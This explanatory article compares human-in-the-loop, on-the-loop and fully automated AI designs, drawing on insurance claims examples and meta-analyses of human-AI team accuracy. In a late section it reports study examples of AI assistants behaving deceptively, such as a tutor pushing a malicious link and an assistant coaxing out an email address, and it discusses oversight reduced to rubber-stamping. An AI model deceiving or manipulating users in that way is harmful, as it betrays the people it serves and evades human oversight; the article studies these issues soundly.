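# Human-in-the-Loop and Fully Automated AI Systems: What Is Rewarded and What Performs Better

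## What separates a human-in-the-loop system from a fully automated one?

In a human-in-the-loop system, a person must decide, approve or do part of the task before the artificial intelligence (AI) output takes effect. In a human-on-the-loop system, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In a fully automated system, each output takes effect without human action, even if people designed the system and audit it later. An organisation can use the same AI model in any of these arrangements.

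*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person had to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's feedback helps to train the model. These different roles help explain why the phrase is ambiguous. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) replace the image of a loop with a causal test. If an output would not take effect without the person, the person was in the loop, a "gate". If it would, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person was on the loop, a "switch". These two roles fall on adjacent levels of an older scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, so a person who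 does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

### One claim, five designs

Suppose a storm cuts the power for 20 hours and a customer claims 250 Australian dollars (AUD) for spoiled food. The insurer has an AI system that can read the claim, check the policy and the weather records, and work out a payment. The German insurer Allianz handles claims much like this one, and three of the five designs below resemble systems in its business.

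The AI can advise while a person decides. Allianz launched its Insurance Copilot in 2024 for car claims in Austria. The software summarises the file, compares the claim with invoices and the description of the incident, flags discrepancies and suggests next steps. The claims handler verifies the information and makes the final decision, so they can catch bad advice as part of their normal work on the claim. The insurer still pays for the handler's time on every claim, and the customer waits until a handler is free.

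The AI can also produce a finished decision for a person to approve. Allianz's Project Nemo, which began in Australia in July 2025, comes close to this. Seven AI agents divide the work of checking coverage, weather and signs of fraud, setting the payout and writing a summary, and a person then makes the payment decision. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the claim reaches the human reviewer in under five minutes, while the whole process takes between a few hours and a day, so most of the wait is outside the agents' part of the work. The reviewer can stop a bad payment if the summary reveals the problem. Allianz calls the agents' output a recommendation, which on paper differs little from a decision awaiting approval. In practice, a handler who is given advice still has to put a decision together instead of approving a finished one.

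Routing sends each case either to the AI or to a person, usually based on how confident each is. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025, with payouts on simple claims within a few hours. When the system is uncertain, the claim goes to a human expert. The expert can catch errors only in the claims they receive, so when the AI is confident but wrong, nobody catches the error before the payout. Other conditions can also trigger human review. For food-spoilage claims in Australia, Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced handlers, so a person reviews the claim before the customer is refused.

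With a person on the loop, the payment goes out unless a supervisor halts it. One supervisor can cover many claims, and the customer waits only for the AI plus any veto window the insurer allows. But the supervisor has to notice an error in time to stop it, which is hard. Baum and Laux, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", point out that watching demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from doing the work. Firms are nonetheless moving toward on-the-loop oversight. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* reports that the IT-services company Cognizant requires people to sign off certain transactions that an agent initiates, and is adding on-the-loop processes as its trust in the agents grows. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treat human-in-the-loop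 as the current default, and many expect a move to on-the-loop oversight.

Finally, the AI can pay or refuse claims by itself while auditors check a sample the next month, too late to stop any individual error. Baum and Laux still class the auditor as on the loop, "asynchronously", but they note that this kind of audit changes only future decisions. For the customer with the spoiled food, the system is fully automated. The timing of the check matters more than whether it is called an audit. If the insurer holds every payment until an overnight review, the reviewer can still intervene and is back on the loop.

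An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. A handler costs AUD 60 an hour, a full assessment takes 15 minutes and an approval takes two. Under routing, half of the claims go to handlers. One supervisor watches 120 claims an hour, and auditors reassess 2% of claims. The example excludes computing costs.

| Design | Who can stop an error before it takes effect | Human cost per claim | Speed |
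|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, person decides | The handler, on every claim | AUD 15.00 | Waits for a free handler |
| AI decides, person approves | The handler, if the error is visible in the summary | AUD 2.00 | Waits for a signature |
| AI routes hard cases to a person | A handler on half of the claims, nobody on the rest | AUD 7.50 on average | Minutes for half, a queue for half |
| AI acts, person watches | The supervisor, if quick enough | AUD 0.50 | Minutes, plus any veto window |
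| AI acts alone, sample audited later | Nobody | AUD 0.30 | Minutes |

Routing takes more reviewer time than approval in this example, even though half of the claims get no human check. Reviewers spend 15 minutes on each hard claim under routing, compared with two minutes on every claim under approval. Which is better depends on what a person can find in two minutes and how well the AI identifies the hard claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest kind, and as one that decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. People who review only aggregate results can cover far more cases, but they see harm to an individual late.

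Real products mix these designs. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in emergencies too quickly for anyone to intervene. Only the lane-changing function is human-in-the-loop, so the term doesn't fit the car as a whole.

### When the person adds a step and no judgement

Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that AI helps the person do it better or faster. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces augmentation back to J. C. R. Licklider's "man-computer symbiosis" of 1960 and Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report on augmenting human intellect. Licklider wanted people to set goals and evaluate results while computers did the routine work needed to prepare for decisions. Tong also reviews the work of computer scientist Ben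 Shneiderman, who treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions. A digital camera, for example, automates a great deal but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

Whether a system has a human in the loop doesn't determine whether it augments or automates work. For example, a clerk at an insurer might receive 200 finished decisions a day and click "approve" on all of them. The clerk is in the loop by the causal test, because no payment goes out without the click. But the AI now assesses the claims, which a person used to do, so the insurer has automated the judgement and kept a manual step.

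Baum and Laux say that a person who approves without genuine judgement does not become an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise says that an approval step completed as a matter of routine provides no oversight. Other cases are less obvious. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), Tony Bader, an executive at a technology company, describes a recruiter, a credit officer and a procurement director who each approve a final decision after AI has ranked the options or scored the risk. They may well think hard about the list they see, but the software has already dropped the candidates it rated low, and nothing on the screen prompts them to ask for those back.

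Labels tend to hide these distinctions. Allianz says that its AI is subject to "human-in-the-loop oversight", but it explains this as designated people who monitor the system and can intervene, which describes a human on the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the phrase misleads so often that writers should distrust it whenever it describes a deployed decision system. They would rather ask whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction, whether its suggestion comes before or after the person's own view, and whether the person's involvement has any evident effect. The causal definition answers only the first question. An outsider can use it to identify who is able to stop an error, but not to learn whether that person ever does.

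The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of US state insurance regulators, faces the same difficulty. Its draft form for examining insurers, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation*, has a field where the company marks each high-risk model as "automate, augment, support". But the right label also depends on the handler, because a model meant to augment someone's work automates it if that person doesn't review the output carefully.

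### Three comparisons, one set of scores

An insurer can measure whether the person helps. Suppose it tests this on 100 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Handlers working alone get 70 right, the AI alone gets 90, and handlers who see the AI's advice before deciding get 84.

The system is a success compared with a person working alone, since the team gets 14 more claims right in every 100. But compared with the AI alone it is a failure, because the insurer pays for handlers and gets six fewer claims right than it would without them. Comparing the AI's 90 correct claims with the person's 70 shows which is more accurate alone, but not how they perform together. All three comparisons are true, so a vendor and a finance director could each honestly cite a different one.

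Suppose the handlers used knowledge the AI lacked to correct three of its ten mistakes, but wrongly overruled it on nine of the 90 claims it had right. They would end up with 84 correct claims (90 + 3 − 9), six fewer than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) names two of the results. "Human augmentation" means that the team beats the person alone. "Synergy" means that the team beats whichever of the two is better alone, a harder test that the teams in pooled experiments fail on average. Human augmentation in this sense compares scores, so it can differ from augmentation as a way of organising work. The clerk who approves everything would bring the team's score to 90, the same as the AI's alone. That counts as a human augmentation gain of 20 points, more than the handlers who read the claims achieve, even though the clerk contributes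 nothing.

In experiments, adding a person to an AI system can raise or lower its accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss one study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so the AI helped even though it was less accurate than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

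The right baseline depends on which designs the insurer can use. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the relevant measure is the gain over unaided people. An insurer free to choose among all five designs also needs the AI-alone score.

Researchers need a common unit to pool experiments that score people in percentages, minutes or quality ratings. The usual choice here is Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. If handlers with AI average 84 correct claims, handlers without it average 70, and individual scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 20, g is about 14 divided by 20, or 0.7.

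In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) express gains in a common unit, g, and flip the sign for measures such as completion time so that a positive g always means better performance. They warn, however, that gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality are not equivalent for practical decisions. An insurer may gladly give up a little accuracy on AUD 250 claims to give an answer on the same day, while a hospital reading scans may not accept less accuracy for a faster result.

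### What accuracy leaves out

Cost and speed are the easiest of the other outcomes to measure, and removing the person usually improves both. At the invented prices above, the advised handlers cost AUD 15 a claim and the later audit costs 30 cents. A design that keeps people needs some other advantage to justify the extra cost.

The severity of errors can be a reason to keep people in the loop. Suppose the AI's ten mistakes include one wrongly refused claim for a burnt-down house worth AUD 400,000, while the team's 16 mistakes are all wrong calls on AUD 250 of spoiled food. The team makes more errors, but they add up to only AUD 4,000. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that in radiology and bail decisions, people may be worth including even when the AI is more accurate on average, if they reduce the number of rare but very serious errors. A single accuracy score can't show whether they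 do, so that has to be tested separately.

Accountability means that someone answers for the outcome. Bader argues that a signature on an approved shortlist shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. Dan Leiva, an adviser on AI who spoke to TechTarget, wants a named person to have the authority to stop a decision without being penalized for using it. Otherwise, he argues, nobody will use it. Worse, a nominal reviewer may let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and shirk responsibility for the harm it does, a concern Wilson and colleagues take from Ben Green's 2022 paper on human oversight of government algorithms.

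Routing may also erode handlers' skill, because it gives them the hard claims and takes away the easy ones they learned on. The analyst Fern Halper described the same problem in call centres to TechTarget: AI takes over much of the junior staff's work, and the exceptions go to people who have had less chance to learn the process. Bader asks who will be the experienced decision-maker in five years. These are plausible worries from practitioners rather than measurements. Vaccaro and colleagues state that their 2026 estimates from pooled experiments do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention, so the experiments cannot confirm or dismiss these worries. An insurer that picks the best of the five designs on this year's scores could find years later that its reviewers can no longer tell when the AI is wrong.

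## Do people and AI together outperform AI alone?

In published experiments, people who work with AI usually do better than people who work without it, but on average they do worse than the better of the two alone. The largest body of evidence is the October 2026 run of AutoAnalysis, a self-updating meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It covers only generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and pools 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences between two groups) from 420 papers. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

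If handlers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 claims in every 100, as in the insurance example, handlers with AI would get about 11 more claims right per 100 than handlers without it. But they would get seven fewer right than either the handlers or the AI alone, whichever did better.

The negative result is based on only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments in which researchers also tested the AI alone, while the comparison with people draws on 451 experiments. Because the two averages describe different sets of experiments, subtracting one from the other doesn't give AI's lead over people. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the 54 may differ systematically from the rest. One difference is that researchers can only score an AI alone on a task it can finish alone, so the negative average is weak evidence about work that needs both a person and an AI.

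### A review run by AI agents

AI agents did nearly all of the reviewing. They started in June 2026 with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For every paper that qualified, they then looked up the papers it cited and the papers that cited it, which brought the pool to 15,495 records. An agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol screened titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, read the full texts, kept 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants. Papers accepted in one cycle become starting points for the next search.

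The authors checked only 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and data extraction), and call this a sanity check, not a formal reliability study. They also had an agent running on Claude Fable 5.1, which is from a different model family, re-examine 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and the full-text disagreements came from papers it couldn't open. It found no wrong figures in the extracted data. However, finding no errors in 30 papers is statistically compatible with errors in up to one paper in ten, and models from different families can make the same mistakes.

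The finding that people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone seems more reliable than the estimated size of the shortfall. Removing the eight experiments with the most unusual results shrank the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20, but it remained statistically significant. The gain over people alone is uncertain for a different reason, because smaller experiments reported larger gains. That pattern can arise when researchers leave disappointing small studies unpublished, and the analysis included only peer-reviewed papers. One standard correction for missing studies added none, but according to the paper, this doesn't settle the matter.

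### What the average hides

The experiments' results vary far more than chance would explain. I², the percentage of that variation that does not come from sampling error, was 92.9% in the 2026 run for the gain over people and 93.8% for the comparison with the better partner. A high I² means that the true effect differs from one setting to another, but it does not measure the size of those differences.

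*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) found an average effect of −0.23 when comparing human-AI teams with the better partner, meaning the human or the AI alone, whichever performed better. It estimated the variance of the true effects at 1.19, a standard deviation of about 1.1. If those effects followed a bell curve, roughly four in ten would be positive. Similarly, among 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored on accuracy, the team beat both partners in 140, or 44%. An insurer that knows only the average should therefore expect a team to do worse than the better partner, but it shouldn't be surprised if its own team does at least as well.

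*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) found that people and AI together outperformed either alone in an experiment on stock ordering. People working alone and a large language model working alone both received recommendations from a conventional optimisation algorithm. In the team condition, people also received the language model's output. Averaged over three scenarios, the team scored 0.534 and the better of the other two arrangements scored 0.484, a gain of about 10% that is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is one experiment on one kind of task, but it shows that a negative average doesn't rule out synergy with a language model.

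The 2024 study pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that people working with AI outperformed people alone, with a pooled effect size of 0.64. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that these results mostly come from simple classifiers that predate the current generation of models, and may not apply to today's systems. For 65 of the 370 effect sizes, the researchers simulated the AI's output instead of using a working system.

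The 2026 analysis excluded simulated systems and simple classifiers, and its studies hardly overlap with the earlier set. The average is still negative with generative AI, which answers part of that objection. In the 2024 data, teams' average compared with the better partner alone rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023, which suggested that teams were improving. The 2026 average of −0.35 doesn't continue that rise, but the tasks and participants differ too much to conclude that teams have got worse.

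### Who was better to begin with

The clearest pattern in the 2024 data is that the team beat both partners, by an average of 0.46, when people were better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. In the fake-review experiment, for example, the AI scored 73% alone and the team scored 69%.

When compared with the AI alone instead of the better partner, teams in the 2024 study did better by an average effect size of 0.30, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Teams easily beat the AI in the roughly one-third of effect sizes where it was the weaker partner, but did worse than the AI in the rest. The average therefore depends heavily on how often researchers tested an AI that was weaker than its human partner.

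The arithmetic behind the split is the same as for the insurer's handlers, who corrected three of the AI's mistakes but introduced nine. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, classify each case by whether the person's own judgement, the AI's output and the final decision were correct. If the team always keeps an answer on which the person and the AI agree, then:

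*team accuracy = AI accuracy + errors caught − correct answers wrongly overruled*

The team outperforms the AI alone only if people correct more errors than they introduce. In the fake-review experiment, people must have introduced four more errors per 100 cases than they corrected.

The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is for a person to improve its results. For example, a claims handler might catch half of the AI's errors but wrongly overrule a tenth of its correct answers. If the AI gets 70 of 100 claims right, the handler corrects 15 errors and introduces seven, for a team score of 78. If a newer AI gets 90 right, the same handler corrects five errors and introduces nine, for a team score of 86, which is higher than before but lower than the AI's score alone. This handler improves the results only when the AI gets fewer than about 83 claims right.

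Working with AI may also change how people behave. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which people's corrections can erode when the AI performs much better than they do. They also found that teams could outperform either the person or the AI alone despite automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), provided that people and the AI tended to make different errors.

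The second comparison in the 2024 study was between decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number, and creation tasks, which had open-ended answers. Human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or AI alone on decision tasks, by an effect size of 0.27, and did better on creation tasks, by 0.19. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, and it came from only 34 effect sizes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines something people do well, such as coming up with the idea for a picture, with routine detail that AI can fill in. In the press release *Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan made the stronger claim that teams were often better than either humans or AI alone on many creative tasks.

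The 2026 run repeats only part of this. It again finds that people gain more from AI when the AI is the stronger partner. AI alone clearly outperformed people on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks. But these gains are relative to people working without AI. For the harder comparison, with whichever partner performs better alone, the 2026 run reports neither the 2024 split by who was stronger nor an advantage for creation tasks. The arithmetic gives good reason to expect the split by strength to persist, but the case for creative work still rests on the small 2024 sample.

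### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI each attempted the whole task. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study left the final decision to a person who had seen the AI's output. In the 2026 run, experiments that divided some of the work between the person and the AI showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to the stronger of the two working alone (p = 0.031).

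The 2024 study had only four effect sizes of this kind, from three experiments, and their average of +0.22 was not statistically significant. The individual experiments are still informative:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback to an AI system, which then produced the assessment. This reached 93% accuracy, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone.
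- An AI system labelled the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and sent the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI system drafted summaries of posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 that people achieved by writing their own.

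In the two successful designs, the AI either produced the final answer or chose who would answer. In the unsuccessful design, people edited the AI's draft, a familiar way to use generative AI at work. Its failure seems to conflict with MIT Sloan's press release, which lists summarising social media posts among the tasks that suit collaboration.

Three experiments are too few to establish a rule. For the 2026 result, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many possible factors, one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests. Testing ten irrelevant factors at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways, such as using easier tasks or more skilled participants. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments before anyone treats division of labour as a cause of better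 performance.

### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

Perhaps people did badly because they had no opportunity to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what participants could learn. The typical participant completed about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, without which people have little basis for judging when to trust the AI.

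Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Among experiments in which the AI explained its output, the average effect relative to the better partner alone was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. The 2024 meta-analysis had found that explanations made no difference on average and suggested that researchers pay less attention to them. If Berger and colleagues are right, that suggestion was premature.

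The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The +0.30 estimate has a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. It is based on 24 effect sizes, and only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. When the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference, which casts some doubt on the idea that a lack of feedback was the main problem.

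None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is correlational. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose clearer tasks or recruit more motivated people. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study features one at a time, and the direction of the result held, but with so few studies, these adjustments can't rule out that a combination of differences explains it. They acknowledge that only experiments varying feedback directly could show that it causes the improvement.

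In three studies that had published case-by-case data, participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals to learn from. That would reduce the team's losses, but people who only learn to follow the AI can at best match it, and to beat it they have to learn which of its answers are wrong.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examines 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, for even a perfectly rational person to work out the best choice.

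Hullman and colleagues' main example is an imagined study in which participants decide whether to book flights. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants learn that it is right 80% of the time. They also see a confidence score, but nobody tells them how common delays are or exactly what the score means. If participants follow a wrong prediction, the researchers running the study might blame over-reliance on AI. Hullman and colleagues argue that the participants couldn't have known the best answer, so their mistakes aren't evidence of bias.

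This objection is strong against claims about why people fail, but weaker against the averages in the meta-analyses. In the fake-review experiment, the team was less accurate than the AI, whatever the reason. Missing information could still bias the comparison, since a model trained on past flights has learned how often delays occur, while the participants have to guess.

Accuracy can also be the wrong measure of a good decision, so even a team's average score can mislead when an experiment measures accuracy but rewards something else. In one version of the flight example, participants lose a dollar for booking a delayed flight and gain 50 cents for booking a punctual one. If they decline a flight, they lose 50 cents if it turns out punctual and gain 80 cents if it is delayed. They should therefore decline any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay. If the chance is 40%, the AI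 would correctly predict that the flight is more likely to be on time, but a sensible participant would still decline it. A researcher who counted only correct predictions would mark that choice as a mistake 60% of the time.

How much either criticism matters outside the laboratory depends on the job. A weather forecaster soon finds out whether it rained, but an insurance handler may never learn that a claim they approved was fraudulent. An experiment without feedback may be quite realistic for work like the handler's. To find out whether feedback would help, an insurer could tell a randomly chosen half of the assisted handlers in its test on old claims the correct answer after each one.

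## When does a human reviewer improve an AI's decisions?

Whether a human reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce depends on the probability that the AI is right (*a*), the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (*c*), and the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils by overruling them (*f*). The AI is wrong in a share 1 − *a* of cases, so review raises accuracy only if:

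*c(1 − a) > fa*

A human reviewer improves an AI's accuracy when they fix more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones fixes 30 cases and introduces 45 errors, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. If the reviewer makes only 2% of the correct answers wrong, they introduce 18 errors and accuracy rises to 91.2%. The reviewer misses 70 of the AI's 100 errors in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many correct answers they change.

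For a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors, the limit on spoiled answers tightens as the AI improves:

| AI accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Largest share of correct answers the reviewer can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75 | 10% |
| 90% | 30 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 15 | 1.6% |
| 98% | 6 | 0.6% |

When an AI is 98% accurate, a reviewer who catches nearly a third of its errors but wrongly overrules one in 100 of its correct answers adds more errors than they remove.

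If there are only two possible answers, such as pay or refuse, the reviewer must be right more than half the time when they overrule the AI to improve accuracy. The reviewer who lowered accuracy to 88.5% overruled 75 decisions and was right in 30 of those cases. An organisation can check this on a sample of cases if it knows the correct outcomes and keeps a record of the AI's answers before review. Counting how often the reviewer overruled the AI is not enough, because the count includes both corrections and new mistakes.

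### What a correction is worth

Better accuracy may still not justify the cost of review. The reviewer who raised accuracy to 91.2% removed a net 1.2 errors per 100 cases. If each review costs $5, the organisation spends $500 per 100 cases, so review saves money only if an error costs more than about $417. Review would therefore not be worthwhile for $250 claims, but it could be for $5,000 claims.

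This calculation gives every error the same cost. If costs differ, the organisation has to compare the losses the reviewer prevents with the losses the reviewer causes. Suppose the reviewer who lowered accuracy to 88.5% corrected 30 errors that would have cost $2,000 each and introduced 45 that cost $250 each. The reviewer prevented $60,000 in losses and caused $11,250. After paying $5,000 for the reviews, the organisation is $43,750 better off, even though its decisions are less accurate.

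A reviewer can also raise accuracy but lose the organisation money. If the reviewer who raised accuracy to 91.2% corrected 30 errors worth $100 each but introduced 18 that cost $1,000 each, the organisation would lose $15,000, plus the cost of the reviews. The average cost of the AI's errors isn't enough to predict whether review will save money, because a reviewer may catch the cheap, obvious errors and miss the expensive ones.

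### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A reviewer who lowers accuracy overall can still raise it on some cases. Suppose the AI is unsure about 200 of the 1,000 cases and gets 60 of those wrong, but gets only 40 of the other 800 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers would fix 18 of the unsure cases and spoil 7, a net gain of 11. On the other 800, the same reviewer would fix 12 and spoil 38, a net loss of 26. Reviewing only the unsure cases would raise accuracy from 90% to 91.1%, whereas reviewing every case would lower it to 88.5%. The organisation would also pay for only a fifth as many reviews.

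The case for routing some decisions to a person depends on whether the AI's confidence identifies errors that the person can correct. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers compared its most common answer with the majority answer of up to three people.

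On 952 test questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time and people alone 49.9%. The researchers used separate questions to set the confidence levels at which a person's answer would replace the AI's. The best of these rules reached 69.3%, or four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

The complementarity region is the set of questions that the AI got wrong and people got right. Its size limits how much routing can add. Here it contained 85 questions, or 8.9% of the total, so perfect routing would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The achievable limit may be lower, because people sometimes guess correctly on multiple-choice questions and no routing rule can predict when they will.

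| Who was right | Questions | Share | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| AI only | 266 | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| People only | 85 | 8.9% | 0.65 |
| Neither | 211 | 22.2% | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on questions that people also got wrong, so a rule that sends low-confidence questions to people sends them many that they can't answer. Raising the threshold to include more of the 85 useful questions also sends people more questions that the AI would have got right. One of the best rules sent people only nine of the 85. Since the net gain was four, it must also have replaced five correct AI answers with wrong ones. Even a threshold chosen using the test answers would have reached only 69.5%.

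Better calibration can't fully solve this. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, the AI is right on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. But an AI that is right 70% of the time could report 70% on every question and be calibrated, and its score would be useless for deciding which questions to send to a reviewer. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting the AI's confidence on the deception questions. With all of them, a wrong answer was about as likely to score higher than a right one as to score lower. Those questions made up 19% of the test set but a third of the complementarity region, so confidence was least informative where people had the most to add.

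The type of question might be a better guide to when a human reviewer helps. In one set of factual questions, all 12 that only people got right needed a single lookup, while the AI did better when it had to combine several facts. In one set of questions about deception, people noticed an assistant coaxing a researcher's email address out of someone, and the AI noticed suspicious links. However, the researchers found these patterns by reading questions whose results they already knew, so a rule that uses the patterns to decide which questions go to people would need testing on new questions.

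These results come from one small model and from people recruited online, who had experience evaluating AI but weren't specialists in the subjects. Specialists would probably get more of the hard science questions right, which would enlarge the complementarity region. A stronger AI would shrink the region if it learned to answer the questions that only people had got right. The "people alone" results may include some help from AI, because participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively.

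An AI can more easily decide when to hand over to a person if it can work out which of them is better placed. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze game in which a language model and a person each had a marker, and the team won when either marker reached the target. On each turn, the model either moved its own marker or gave the move to the person. Three models that could solve the mazes alone gave the person the first move about 80% of the time when the person's route was shorter, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, didn't make this distinction. The only human players were four of the researchers. The models also had a full map from which they could work out both routes, whereas an AI answering a factual question has no such map of what the person knows.

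Organisations can also require approval only for certain types of action. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) simulated this with data-analysis teams. Adding two simulated colleagues to an AI agent lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.63. The score recovered when the team agreed in advance who knew what, which actions needed approval and who would give it. Because language models played all the colleagues, the result doesn't show how people would behave, but it does justify running the experiment with people.

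### Showing people the AI's answers

A system can show a person what the AI suggests instead of choosing between the person's answer and the AI's. Xu and colleagues did this for the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer.

On 122 of these questions, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without the AI's suggestions to 38.3% with them, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from the 46 questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. The suggestions helped people recognise correct answers but didn't clearly help them catch errors. Participants showed automation bias, adopting the AI's suggestion 61% of the time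 when it was wrong.

The override condition explains how these participants could match the AI's accuracy. When they saw its suggestions, they answered correctly on 24.6% of the questions it had got wrong and incorrectly on 39.1% of those it had got right. Their corrections offset their mistakes only because the AI was wrong on most of the questions. At the same rates, reviewers would lower the accuracy of an AI that was right 90% of the time to about 57%.

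The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier. For example, someone who has read a long story can test a proposed answer by rereading the relevant passage. On tedious problems, people tended to use the suggestion to skip the careful work that would have exposed its errors. They also seemed to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

The researchers also tried an approach that hid less of the reasoning. The AI split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked a person for help with the rest. On 20 factual questions, this approach got 55% right, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone. But it failed on all 17 deception questions. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The system split the conversation into ten questions about weeds,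 plants and cats. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the reviewer had no chance to correct the error.

### Is a more accurate AI a better partner?

So far the reviewer's correction rates have stayed the same as the AI improves. If they change, a more accurate AI could make the team worse. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, made an early version of this argument, before today's language models. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case themselves. A correct decision earns one point, a mistake costs a penalty, and solving the case costs some effort. The person does best to accept the AI's answer whenever:

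*AI's confidence ≥ person's accuracy − cost of solving ÷ (1 + penalty for a mistake)*

Suppose a correct decision earns one point, a mistake loses one point, and a reviewer who solves a case themselves is always right but loses half a point for the effort. The reviewer should accept any answer in which the AI is at least 75% confident, because the effort saved outweighs the occasional error. If a mistake loses nine points, the threshold rises to 95%.

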